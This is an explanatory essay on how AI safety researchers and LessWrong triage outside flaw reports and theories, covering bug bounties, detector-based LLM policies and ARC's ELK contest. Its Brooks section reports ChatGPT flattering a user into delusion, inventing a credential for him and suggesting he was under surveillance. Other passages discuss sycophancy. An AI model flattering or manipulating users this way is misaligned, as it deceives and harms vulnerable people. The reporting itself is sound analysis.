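# How AI safety researchers triage outsider and amateur contributions

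## What outsiders send, and what it costs to read it

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Most professional researchers in the field work at AI companies, universities or specialised institutes. Outsiders, meaning people with no post at or contract with the organisation that receives their work, also contribute. They include amateurs, who do not do such work for a living. Organisations that invite outside work usually get more than they can study closely, so their staff triage it by quickly deciding which submissions to review fully, redirect or drop.

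Outsiders send three kinds of submissions. A theory is an argument about how to make AI safe or why a proposed method will fail. A flaw report describes a condition or behaviour of a deployed system that allows a breach of a safety or security policy. An observation records something unexpected that a model did, whether or not the sender claims anything is wrong. A reviewer can reproduce a flaw and can repeat an observation on the same model, but has to read a theory and challenge its reasoning because there is nothing to rerun.

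### What a reviewer has to do

Flaws have the best-developed vocabulary, most of it borrowed from computer security. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and designed a new one. They treat "flaw" as the broadest term because it requires neither intent to harm nor actual harm. They call an event an "incident" once harm has occurred. Safety engineers call conditions that may lead to an incident a "hazard", while security professionals call them a "vulnerability".

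To reproduce a flaw, a reviewer needs to know which system the reporter used, and developers told Longpre and colleagues that the model's name is not enough to identify it. Claude, Anthropic's large language model (LLM), comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. But most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the rest to free text. Developers also update online services without showing users a version number, so a flaw may disappear before anyone checks it, which can make a true report look false.

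Even a successful reproduction may not settle the matter, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where 495 participants filed 200 reports on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each report had to show that OLMo fell short of its published documentation. The most common reason for rejection was that a report gave one example of a known type of failure and no evidence that the failure was systematic. A single bad answer might fall within an error rate that everybody already accepts. The judges also had a log of every prompt and output, so participants could not hide the model's successes from them. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the data.

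An observation raises the same statistical problem. Suppose a model does something odd in one run out of twenty. A reviewer who repeats the input twenty times still has a 36% chance of seeing nothing, so the observer's record of how often the behaviour appeared, and in how many attempts, matters as much as the transcript. The reviewer must then decide whether the behaviour is a problem at all. McGregor and colleagues cite two cases in which no attacker was involved, but lawyers submitted court briefs containing case law that an LLM had invented. They ask whether such events are the expected result of a known failure rate or a sign of something deeper. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted said the answer can depend on scale, since sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may look trivial in one conversation and become severe across millions.

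Whether a model's behaviour counts as a flaw or just an observation can depend on the model's documentation. One DEF CON participant, with a background in policy research, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The documentation given to participants could be read as supporting that use, so the behaviour contradicted a written claim, and the developers changed the document to rule out legal advice.

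Theories take the most time to review. In January 2024 a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, turned to an outsider's argument that nobody could keep a sufficiently general AI safe over the long term. One commenter was 90% sure that the writing was "obvious crankery". A defender answered that a fund had given the outsider $170,000 and that an established researcher had by then spent six hours discussing the argument with the outsider. The defender said this researcher could explain what the outsider meant, but did not say that the researcher agreed. By this account, it took an expert six hours to understand the claim, which a reviewer of a flaw report usually understands from the start.

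### From the submission form to someone who can act

Outsiders send their work to several kinds of places. AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their own reporting channels. Research institutes take reports on models they have built, as the Allen Institute did. Theories tend to go to forums, above all LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish. Flaw reports often go through companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host bug bounties for other organizations. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports that meet published rules. Public bodies and volunteer databases also collect reports.

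Most of these intakes share six steps: scope, access, first screening, verification, reply or reward, and routing. Scope is the published list of what the organisation will and will not consider. Some of the systems that Longpre and colleagues compared take only vulnerabilities, some only incidents, and some nearly everything. Their own design does not restrict scope, because they reason that a broad scope excludes fewer good reports, but it needs extra questions to sort what comes in.

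Access covers who may submit and how much they must fill in. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. The forms range from 7 fields (OpenAI's Bugcrowd form) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems). Recipients want long forms because details speed up triage, but reporters want short ones, and security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that a long list of required fields would deter people from reporting.

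Someone then takes a quick first look. At LessWrong, a team member reads each newcomer's first post or comment before it appears, according to *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the site's announcement of a public list of what it turns away. The DEF CON judges thought of each report as a small peer review and spent full effort only on reports that had passed quicker checks. They sent most reports back at the first check because the reported flaw was not significant enough.

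Verification is the slow part. On bounty platforms, a reviewer must reproduce each report and score its severity before the company can decide how urgent it is, and analysts must also remove duplicates. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how LLMs score such reports, calls this a throughput problem. At Google, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a security engineer first decides whether the report concerns a security bug and, if it does, reproduces it and assesses its impact. This can take a couple of weeks. If the engineer accepts the report, a panel votes on it, usually within another two or three weeks. Most reports never give a product team a bug to fix.

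People who send in a report may get money, thanks or a label in reply. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the labels used on HackerOne. A "resolved" report described a real vulnerability that the company fixed, while an "informative" one contained useful information but required no security action. The other labels are duplicate, not applicable and spam.

Routing gets a valid finding to whoever can act on it, who may work somewhere else. Meta (2025), in a review of its bounty programme, describes a researcher who reported a serious bug affecting its Quest headsets. Meta traced the bug to code written by another firm, Unity, and put the researcher in touch with Unity, which fixed it. A theory has no product team to act on it. If a forum accepts it, other people can read it, but they may not do anything about it.

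### The arithmetic of screening

All of these intakes face the same trade-off, and a few terms make it easier to state. The base rate is the share of all submissions that are valuable, before anyone has looked at them. A false positive is a worthless submission that the first screening passes on for full review. A false negative is a valuable one that the screening rejects or that everyone ignores. Precision measures how good the surviving pile is:

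precision = valuable submissions sent to full review ÷ all submissions sent to full review

Accuracy would be a poor measure of how well a reviewer triages submissions. If 2% of them are valuable, a reviewer who rejects everything is right 98% of the time.

Few organisations publish the share of submissions that turn out to be valid. Meta does, for a programme that deals mostly with ordinary software bugs. It received around 13,000 submissions in 2025, of which almost 800, or about 6%, were valid. Four years earlier, Meta (2021) reported around 25,000 submissions and just over 800 bounties for the year, about 3%. The number of useful reports hardly changed between those years, while total submissions roughly halved. The valid share is much higher in public archives. Zheng and colleagues collected 9,942 reports that HackerOne had disclosed, and 86% of them were valid. The programmes differ,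 but the most likely reason for so large a gap is that rejected reports seldom become public, so anyone who judges outsiders by the archive will greatly overestimate the average submission. No comparable figure exists for theories.

Whether to give a submission a full review is a matter of expected value. Let *p* be the chance that it is valuable, *V* what a valuable one is worth and *C* the cost of the review. The review pays when

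*p* × *V* > *C*

The central issue in the exchange over the impossibility argument was this inequality. The defender argued that even a reader who was 95% sure the reasoning was unsound should ask how valuable the argument would be if it held.

In a hypothetical example, an organisation receives 200 submissions a month, of which 4 are valuable, and a full review takes 3 hours. Reviewing everything would take 600 hours, more than three people working full time. Instead, a reviewer first skims each submission for 10 minutes, which takes about 33 hours in total. The reviewer keeps 3 of the 4 valuable submissions and wrongly keeps 10% of the other 196, or about 20. Fully reviewing the remaining 23 or so takes about 68 hours, and 13% of them are valuable. Skimming and full review together take about 101 hours, and one valuable submission is lost.

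Now let the worthless submissions rise from 196 to 396 while everything else stays the same.

| | Review everything | Skim first | Skim first, 396 worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Base rate | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Sent to full review | 200 | 23 | 43 |
| Precision | 2% | 13% | 7% |
| Total hours | 600 | 101 | 194 |
| Valuable submissions found | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Hours per find | 150 | 34 | 65 |

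The time reviewers spend to find one good submission rises from about 34 hours to about 65, even though neither the good submissions nor the reviewers' skill has changed.

The table's figures hold only if the organisation can find the extra hours. If it still has only 101 hours when submissions double to 400, skimming them takes 67 hours. The remaining 34 are enough for about 11 full reviews, though 43 submissions deserve one. If the team picks those 11 at random from the 43, the expected number of finds drops from 3 a month to less than 1.

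A team in that position will probably raise its bar and accept that it will wrongly reject more good work. Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, made this case in *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), when public interest in AI was bringing in many new users. Ruby argued that, for a given level of judgement, a moderator can only wrongly accept fewer people by wrongly rejecting more, or the reverse, and that the right balance depends on volume. With ten times as many newcomers, the site might have to risk many wrong rejections because it could not absorb that many bad contributors. The pressure has continued. A reply in *Raemon's Shortform*, another moderator's running notes, mentions 10 to 20 submissions a day from people relying heavily on chatbots.

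How well reviewers skim matters as much as how many submissions they receive. If they let through 30% of the worthless submissions instead of 10%, each find among the original 200 would take about 73 hours, which is more than if the number of submissions doubled. This could happen without any reviewer becoming careless. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes that a well-written report used to be a fair sign of careful analysis, but anyone can now generate one. The hard part of triage has therefore moved from spotting obviously bad reports to finding out whether a tidy one describes anything real. The trend can reverse, as it did at the open-source project curl, where the share of valid reports fell and later recovered.

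Reviewers also look for other signals that are quick to check, such as the submitter's track record. McGregor and colleagues recommend this, having seen how Bugcrowd filters submissions by past success. It probably raises precision, but the errors fall on newcomers, who have no record. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of HackerOne reports with similar content and the same category but different outcomes, and found that reporters with higher reputations did better in borderline cases. A reputation filter would most affect "incidental" researchers, who file a bug as a hobby or because they ran into one while using a product. Wang and colleagues think most participants in Google's programme are in this group.

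Organisers' rules also change the base rate. The DEF CON judges wanted evidence of systematic failure and offered $500 for it. When participants grew discouraged on the first day, the judges added a $50 prize for an interesting single example. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give answers its developer meant it to refuse, and so many arrived that the judges stopped paying the small prize for them by the end of the day. One security engineer, annoyed first by the high bar and then by the change of rules, kept talking to the judges, learned to build a systematic case and left with $2,350, including a bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. Unlike in the invented example, participants could try again after a rejection. That can turn a worthless submission into a valuable one,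 but it required staffing what amounted to a help desk for two days.

The inequality also gives a rough test of whether skimming is worthwhile. Skimming saves 499 hours a month and loses one valuable submission. If such a submission is worth less to the organisation than 499 hours of its reviewers' time, about three months of one person's work, skimming is right. If it is worth more, the organisation should read everything. A minor bug is clearly worth less. A theory that might redirect a field, or a flaw that affects every major model, could be worth more, and the decision then depends on *p*, which nobody knows well.

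### Why nobody can count what was missed

Reviewers notice every false positive because they spend three hours on it and get nothing useful from it, but they discover a false negative only if someone rechecks the rejected submissions.

In the example, the skim leaves about 177 rejections, one of which is valuable. The team might pick 20 at random and give each a full review. That would take 60 hours, more than half the time it spent on the whole month's intake, and the chance of including the valuable submission would be 20 in 177, or about 11%. Finding none would prove very little, because even if the skim had lost five valuable submissions, a sample of 20 would miss all five about 55% of the time. Over a year, the team would spend 720 hours on these reviews and could expect to recover one or two of the twelve valuable submissions it had lost.

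LessWrong has tried to pass this work to volunteers. It publishes its rejections, usually with a reason, so that anyone can search them for good work that was wrongly turned away. Ruby, who proposed the list, wrote that other people had caught some of the moderators' mistakes and that presumably others had gone unnoticed. The list helps volunteers find such mistakes, but their finds can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they open what looks interesting instead of picking at random. The finds only set a minimum for the number of mistakes.

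A company that receives flaw reports has less freedom to publish the ones it rejects. McGregor and colleagues note that publishing a flaw warns users but also shows bad actors how to exploit it until somebody fixes it. Most rejected reports would be harmless to publish, but those rejected by mistake would be harmful, and the company cannot tell which those are.

A team could also plant submissions of known quality among the real ones and count how many get past the skim. This would measure the skim directly, but only for the kinds of work the team already recognises as good, and an outsider's most useful contribution may be of a kind the team doesn't recognise.

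Even the 11% is generous, because it depends on the second reader seeing the value the first one missed. That is reasonable to expect when the submission reports a flaw, provided the system has not changed in the meantime. When the submission is a theory, a second reader may spend as long on it as the researcher in the 2024 exchange did and understand clearly what the author meant, but still not know whether the theory is true.

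## How LessWrong screens newcomers' theories

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. An outsider with a theory of alignment has few places to send it apart from the occasional prize contest. AI companies' report forms are for flaws in products. On the Alignment Forum, a site where many professional alignment researchers publish, only members can post without review. The forum's guide, *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), tells people with no ties to the field's institutions to start on LessWrong, which is run by the same team and open to anyone.

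Chatbots also direct people to LessWrong. In 2025, after a LessWrong moderator complained about a run of strange submissions, a user spent 20 minutes asking chatbots where to post such material. Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and a smaller service recommended LessWrong in every answer. The check was informal, with no fixed questions, and the user had previously mentioned LessWrong to some of the chatbots while logged in, but Grok and ChatGPT gave similar lists in private browsing sessions. If the finding holds, the number of theories LessWrong receives is a poor measure of how many people write. One commenter had reasoned that if a single site received this many, the total must be alarming, but chatbots may be steering much of the total to that site.

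### A first post's route through review

LessWrong's moderators used to either publish a weak first post and let readers vote it down, which wasted readers' time and left bad posts in search results, or block it without anyone else knowing. They often disagreed about what to block, and they disliked blocking posts out of public view. In 2023 they began to block weak submissions and publish the rejections, as they explain in *[New] Rejected Content Section*.

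One moderator said in 2025 that they try to spend a few minutes reviewing each new user. Nobody can work through a long theory in that time, so the moderators want newcomers to make the job easier. In guidance they drafted in 2023, the moderators compared a first post to an admissions essay and asked newcomers to explain, in about three sentences, whom the post is for and what its main point is.

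Posts about AI face a higher bar than posts on other subjects because so many arrive. One moderator's notes from 2023 describe two recurring proposals. Some newcomers suggested building an AI that does nothing. The moderator compared this to a very expensive rock, since other people would still build AIs that act. Other newcomers suggested telling an AI to do something that sounds helpful in English, but didn't explain how to make it do even roughly that.

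A moderator who rejects a post ticks one or more standard reasons, and the author receives a longer explanation of each. The reasons include beginner-level AI content, failure to address earlier discussion, muddled reasoning and an introduction that does not reveal the point. Another, "missing some rationality basics", covers authors who leave terms undefined or never express uncertainty. Moderators often add a custom note.

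LessWrong's *Moderation Log* shows moderators applying these reasons. One newcomer asked whether computational irreducibility, the idea that the fastest way to predict some processes is to run them, would limit a superintelligent AI. The moderators rejected the question because it did not address earlier discussion. They rejected a product manager's essay as low-quality or beginner-level, though its author had defended a PhD thesis on neural networks in 2011. They also rejected a paper on sycophancy, with a note that its abstract was too long.

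A moderator rejected another essay with the reason "I can't tell offhand if there is novel stuff here". The moderator meant that the essay's value was hard to see quickly, not that it had none. In terms of the review inequality, the moderator guessed that *p* was too low to justify *C*.

A moderator can check most of the standard reasons for rejection in minutes, for example by seeing whether the opening states a point or the author cites earlier arguments, and rarely has to decide whether a theory is true. This suits the volume of submissions, but it probably works against a newcomer who has a sound idea and has not read the site's literature. A commenter on the 2023 guidance asked the moderators to distinguish such newcomers from people who repeat familiar arguments. The commenter welcomed challenges to the field's basic assumptions, but thought that someone who asks why people can't just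 unplug a dangerous AI should first read the existing replies.

Authors who disagree with a rejection can message the moderators, raise it in a monthly open thread or write a post about moderation in general. The moderators argue that the system should make newcomers less afraid to post, because the worst outcome is now feedback from the team instead of downvotes from many readers. One reader who browsed the rejected posts found an article in Chinese and a video message to one of the site's founders, and gained more respect for the moderators. The same reader noticed milder cases, such as beginners' questions, that would be welcome once a month but not every day, so the decision depends on the number of similar posts as well as the post itself.

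Some newcomers take rejection badly. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, that they were banned from LessWrong after trying to publish an alignment idea there. They had wanted critique and thought the episode showed a wider problem with gatekeeping.

### Getting onto the Alignment Forum

Any Alignment Forum member can promote a LessWrong post to that forum, and the post's author may then join the discussion there. The forum had about 50 to 100 members in 2021. People usually become members only after several existing members are excited about their work, and doing alignment research for a living is not enough to qualify.

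Non-members can also submit directly. According to the guide, they will get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if they are rejected. Meanwhile, the post appears on LessWrong, where the administrators watch how people react. If several forum members are already discussing it, the administrators will probably promote it. Busy experts thus do much of the sorting by choosing what to read, but a post that none of them opens has little chance of promotion.

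The organisers openly accept this loss because they want researchers to trust that everything on the forum is worth reading, "even at the expense of some false negatives". *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* agrees that the forum needed a bar, but objects that nobody outside could see how the organisers applied it and suggests that they may have overlooked deserving people. The organisers defend the bar on the grounds that almost every researcher they consulted when setting up the forum refused to take part in an open one. If those researchers meant it, an open forum would have lost the readers outsiders most wanted to reach.

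### How many arrive

The LessWrong moderator Raemon reported 10 to 20 submissions a day that relied on chatbots, and wrote in 2025 about new users who claimed to have discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to one. Their posts generally looked AI-written, and their evidence was usually a transcript in which the user had led the chatbot to play a newly conscious AI.

The estimate was too high. A colleague's table showed an average closer to 8 a day for the previous month, and rising. The average had once been below 1, so even the corrected figure was at least an eightfold increase.

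Raemon found the average of 8 a day puzzling, because the team had about 30 new users to process each morning and seemed to reject more than half of them, probably more than three quarters (over 22), for low-quality LLM writing. The table left out comments, but these explain little of the gap, since there were only about 80 that month, fewer than 3 a day. Raemon suggested that the impression might lump together several kinds of bad submission, and that moderators sometimes put off the unpleasant task, so that one morning's queue held more than a day's arrivals. Queues of 60 were fairly common. The average of 8 is therefore a better estimate of how many such posts arrive each day than one based on the 30, which is the size of the queue a moderator faces.

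Software has since taken over much of the rejecting. In March 2026 a critic of the site's rules searched the public log and found that moderators had rejected only about 12 posts by hand for LLM writing in six months, while the vast majority of rejections were automatic. The critic compared the 12 with the 507 posts that appeared in February alone and concluded that the manual burden was light, but this was partly because the detector had already handled most of the rejections.

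### The rules on text from LLMs

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* set out the site's first detailed rules in March 2025. At the time, a moderator said that 4 or 5 LLM-written posts arrived each day and that they were clearly worse than the rest. The policy barred first-time writers from including any LLM text. Established users could draft with an LLM if they added significant value, vouched for every statement, avoided the typical chatbot style and spent at least one minute per 50 words. They could also put unedited LLM text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open.

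Under the current policy, an AI agent (a program that acts with little supervision) normally needs a human co-author. It may submit alone if it has information that is not widely known and has thought through why publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

In practice, the ban on chatbot style amounted to a ban on LLM writing. The moderators later admitted that they had enforced it fairly consistently against newcomers and "very inconsistently" against existing users. In March 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced a replacement. Authors must now put any text that an LLM wrote or substantially edited inside a block that names the model. They don't have to label light edits, or facts and arguments that they found with an LLM's help and wrote up in their own words.

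Software scans the text outside the blocks and rejects a post that scores above a threshold. It already screened newcomers' posts this way, and the new policy extended the screening to established users and lowered the threshold. Newcomers may use the blocks too, but the moderators warned that a first post that was mostly LLM text was unlikely to be accepted.

The moderators justify the rule by treating writing as testimony. They drew on an earlier LessWrong essay, which argues that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as the words, that LLM text has none, and that people should therefore not share it as if someone had written it. The moderators think it is enough that the named author did not produce the words, whether or not there is thinking behind LLM text. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author may reread the sentence and find that they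 aren't. The text has then misinformed the reader about what the author believes.

An author's testimony matters more for a theory than for a report of a flaw, because a reviewer who doubts a theory has to question its author. Those questions help little if the author cannot explain the argument.

Raemon gave a different reason, arguing that anyone who publishes a sentence is vouching that it is worth reading, whether or not they believe it. Another user added that people prove they have put in some work by writing something themselves, and that LLMs greatly weaken this proof.

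### Objections to the rules

Neel Nanda, an established researcher in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), objected that the 2026 policy seemed to cover his posts. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his writing, and edits the result. He argued that the policy, read literally, would have required him to label several popular posts as LLM output, and said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. He expected readers to take such a label as a sign of "slop".

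The moderators replied that lightly edited dictation was fine, and that all four posts he had linked scored zero on their detector. Nanda then proposed letting authors declare that they stood by a text as fully as if they had written it. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, thought that was roughly the right standard but did not trust people to apply it to themselves, because even users with high karma (the site's score for past contributions) had been getting it wrong too often. He offered to check individual posts before publication.

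The exchange showed that moderators were applying a narrower rule than the written one. They treat a text as LLM output if it scores high on the detector or sounds to them like a chatbot. A detector measures phrasing, not whether the author believes what the text says, so someone could paraphrase a chatbot's argument, understand little of it and still pass.

Several readers cared more about where the facts came from. One pointed to a post on solar storms, researched with LLM help, that the moderators had chosen to promote. Another user had shown it to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended the post conceded that it probably contained more errors than he wanted, but he still thought its main thesis was sound and that critics were wrong to focus on the LLM. The 2026 rule would not have required a label for such research if the author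 wrote the text.

People who rely on LLMs for help with language had a harder time. When the 2025 policy came out, a non-native speaker with a TOEFL score above 90 complained that authors had to write polished English that didn't look like a chatbot's. A moderator replied that such writers' position was unfair but no worse than before LLMs existed. The moderator said that exceptions for second-language writers or people with disabilities would force the team to investigate who qualified, when it already spent too long on submissions. Another non-native speaker was unsympathetic to the complaint and suggested accepting a few grammar mistakes or asking a person to read the draft.

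Some newcomers say LessWrong's moderators wrongly accused them of using LLMs. One reported being rejected for LLM writing despite not having used an LLM. Another, who supported the rule's aim, ran old papers through two commercial detectors, QuillBot and GPTZero, and got scores of 55%, 60% and 70% for text that no AI had written or edited. This writer likes dashes and a formal, structured style, and argued that the site was punishing the careful prose it claimed to value. The test did not include Pangram, the detector the moderators mention using, so it is weak evidence of how often they make this mistake.

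The same writer reported that vendors claim error rates below 1%, while independent studies have found rates of 10% or more. If 200 newcomers a month write every word themselves, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them will lead to 2 rejections, and one that wrongly flags 10% will lead to 20. LessWrong has not published its own rate, and it can't be estimated from the list of rejected posts because readers usually can't tell which authors are telling the truth.

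In 2025 a moderator said that recent models had made detection much harder within a month or two, and that style cues, which save time on each newcomer, might soon stop working. Some users concluded that the policy was futile. The moderators replied that they were rejecting several people a day under it, could ban anyone who lied to them, and would replace it when it stopped making sense.

The critic who had counted the manual rejections also asked why a good piece of alignment research that someone had spent weeks guiding an LLM to produce should carry the same label as something that took five minutes. A moderator replied that unlabelled LLM text would make the site worse, and that LLMs could not yet do alignment research by themselves, at least at a reasonable cost. If they became able to, the moderator said, people would have to rethink much more than a forum's rules. The policy therefore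 depends partly on a judgement about what models could do in March 2026.

### Labelling instead of rejecting

The Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, also receives alignment theories and runs posts through Pangram. Unlike LessWrong, it has used the scores since July 3, 2026 to automatically label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Posts with low scores get no label.

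LessWrong's moderators first asked authors to disclose LLM use. Some people who had barely used an LLM added needless disclaimers, while others posted barely edited LLM text with a note claiming that they had revised it heavily. The moderators checked these disclosures against Pangram, an AI-text detector, and found it "remarkably accurate", though they published no error rate. They set the thresholds for labeling AI writing so that some posts with a little of it would go unlabeled. Authors can see their label while drafting and can dispute it by email.

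| | LessWrong, 2025 | LessWrong, since March 2026 | Effective Altruism Forum, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM text from a newcomer | Forbidden | Allowed in labelled blocks, but approval is unlikely | Allowed |
| LLM text from an established user | Allowed after heavy editing, or in a folded section | Allowed in labelled blocks | Allowed |
| What a high detector score leads to | Automatic rejection, for newcomers | Automatic rejection, for everyone | A label on the post |
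| What a wrongly flagged author loses | Publication, unless an appeal succeeds | Publication, unless an appeal succeeds | Some readers, unless an appeal succeeds |

Labelling makes the detector's mistakes less harmful, since a wrongly flagged theory stays visible and someone may still read it. But readers then have to do the sorting. The Effective Altruism Forum's moderators had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. Some readers will also skip anything with a label, as one commenter there said they probably would if an LLM had written half the words. For an unknown author, that may not be much better than rejection. A site that gets dozens of weak posts a day has more reason to reject them than one that gets a few, and the Forum's moderators said they would reconsider if low-effort posts began to drive out good writers.

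### Tests that authors can run themselves

Raemon had wanted a standard article to talk people out of believing they had awakened a chatbot, and the LessWrong team commissioned one in 2025. According to the article, developers first train an LLM to predict text, which makes it very good at guessing what kind of person is writing, and then train it further on which answers people like. A user who asks leading questions about consciousness is therefore likely to get the spiritual conversation those questions imply, while one who appears to be a serious researcher on the verge of a discovery gets an admiring assistant. Asking for "brutally honest" criticism does not help much, because a model that attacks every idea is no better at telling good ones from bad ones.

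The essay also explains why reviewers reject papers on style. A paper written with an LLM reads the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless, and experienced readers have seen dozens of worthless ones, so they stop reading when they recognise the LLM's style. The essay advises newcomers to write up the idea without any help, in a few sentences at first, and show it to other people.

A companion piece by the LessWrong user eggsyntax, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), deals with supposed discoveries in science and mathematics. It lists warning signs, including a long conversation in which an LLM confirms the breakthrough, no earlier peer-reviewed work in the field, and words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "coherence". It then offers two tests and advice on presenting any idea that passes them.

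The quicker test is to show the work to a leading model that has never discussed it, with memory and personalisation switched off. Authors should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. In the suggested prompt, the user asks for a critical analysis without revealing that the work is their own, since models tend to flatter the person they are talking to. The user also asks the model to consider several hypotheses about the project and give each a probability. Eggsyntax warns authors not to take a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which will probably persuade them to dismiss the criticism.

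Next, the author should turn the idea into a specific, quantitative prediction that other theories do not make, register it publicly before collecting data, and run the experiment. Pure mathematics is exempt from this step. If the idea survives, the author should write the shortest and simplest version possible, link to the evidence and politely ask for comments. Telling scientists at length how important the work is will make them less likely to read it.

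Commenters tried the fresh-model test and got mixed results. One submitted a deliberately dubious essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the author's own opinion. Eggsyntax had also found Gemini too flattering and planned to stop recommending it. GPT-5 Pro ranked another commenter's long text, which the commenter called "AI slop", above several well-known essays, though a differently worded prompt got it classed as crank work. These trials suggest that a fresh model's criticism deserves attention but its praise means little. Researchers have since tested more carefully how well models judge research.

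Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong user, objected that much real science would fail the prediction test. Scientists do useful work when they make observations without a hypothesis, build instruments, explain existing results more simply or leave the experiment to someone else. He also thought authors would see the test as an arbitrary barrier meant to win the argument. He would instead ask them whether they know the state of the art in their field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to other scientists.

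Eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the requirement for a testable prediction. Many of the failed theories contain no claim precise enough to be wrong, and some add quantities in different units. If the advice admitted that good science sometimes needs no testable prediction, people fooled by a chatbot would assume their theory was the exception. Eggsyntax asked for a better way to avoid discouraging valid work without giving them that excuse.

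The objection applies especially to alignment. A theory about systems nobody has built may yield no experiment an amateur could run today, and an argument that some kind of AI can never be safe, like the one that took an established researcher six hours to discuss, is hard to turn into a number. Steiner's questions fit such theories better, but they are harder to answer honestly, because someone who doesn't know a field well may not notice what they have missed.

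A reader who was developing a theory with an LLM's help reported recognising their project in the piece's warning signs and feeling "crushed and humiliated". They half convinced themselves that the advice did not apply, since their work was in an older tradition of observation and reasoning, and they carried on. Eggsyntax had predicted this response, but someone with a good theory of that kind would respond the same way.

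### Theories sent by email

After writing to experts and never hearing back, the same reader decided to prepare a paper for peer review, because reviewers would have to make a good-faith attempt to evaluate it.

The best-documented case of such messages comes from Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto whom the New York Times profiled in August 2025. Brooks had no history of mental illness. In May 2025, he talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet, according to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of the Times article. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes what happened when he tried to tell people.

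Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began with a question about pi. He had not finished high school, and he repeatedly asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT reassured him each time. After nine days, convinced that he had broken modern encryption, he wrote at its urging to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other institutions. He also messaged cryptographers across North America. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he added "independent cryptography researcher" to his LinkedIn profile so that people would take him seriously. An expert who checked his profile to decide whether to read on would have seen a credential that the chatbot had proposed.

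Almost nobody answered Brooks. Two days later, one cryptographer sent him some puzzles to solve with his method, then stopped replying. This was efficient triage, because anyone who can break modern encryption can prove it by solving a puzzle, and the claimant does the work. Alignment researchers have no equivalent puzzle for testing a general theory of safe AI.

Brooks later believed that he had decoded a message from space, and wrote to the astronomer Jill Tarter and dozens of junior researchers. None replied. Their silence gave Brooks no reason to think he was wrong, though they were right that the claim was worthless, and answering every such message in detail would have been a poor use of their time. Earlier, while he was waiting for the cryptographers, ChatGPT had told him that a security agency was probably watching him, and he had begun to check the street for agents before going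 out.

Another chatbot, Gemini, finally changed Brooks's mind. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025), an excerpt from the Times article, attributes this to Gemini receiving the whole scenario in one message instead of building it up over many. But according to Milton, Brooks had already asked Gemini leading questions once, and it told him he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked. On May 24 he opened a new chat and asked neutrally, as a hypothetical, how likely it was that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real near zero. The claim was new to Gemini the first time too, so the way Brooks asked probably mattered at least as much.

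Unlike LessWrong, which has a public list of its rejections, researchers leave no public record when they ignore an emailed theory, so nobody knows how many good ones they have received.

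## How prize contests judge ideas from strangers

Researchers have no obligation to answer a stranger who emails them a theory, and most never do. Organisers of prize contests, however, promise to read what strangers send. They can usually keep this promise because they pose one problem, publish what will count as an answer, and judge all the entries within a fixed period. In terms of the review inequality, they raise *p* by telling entrants which ideas have already failed. They also lower *C* because every entry addresses the same question, so the judges have to learn its difficulties only once.

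In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran the best-documented contest of this kind. ARC was then about a year old and consisted of two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC's problem was "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. In ARC's illustration, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating traps and locks that are too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner sees only a camera picture. The AI's plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens, and the picture would look the same as if the diamond were safe. But the AI has to work out what the camera would show, so its calculations should contain the information about the photograph.

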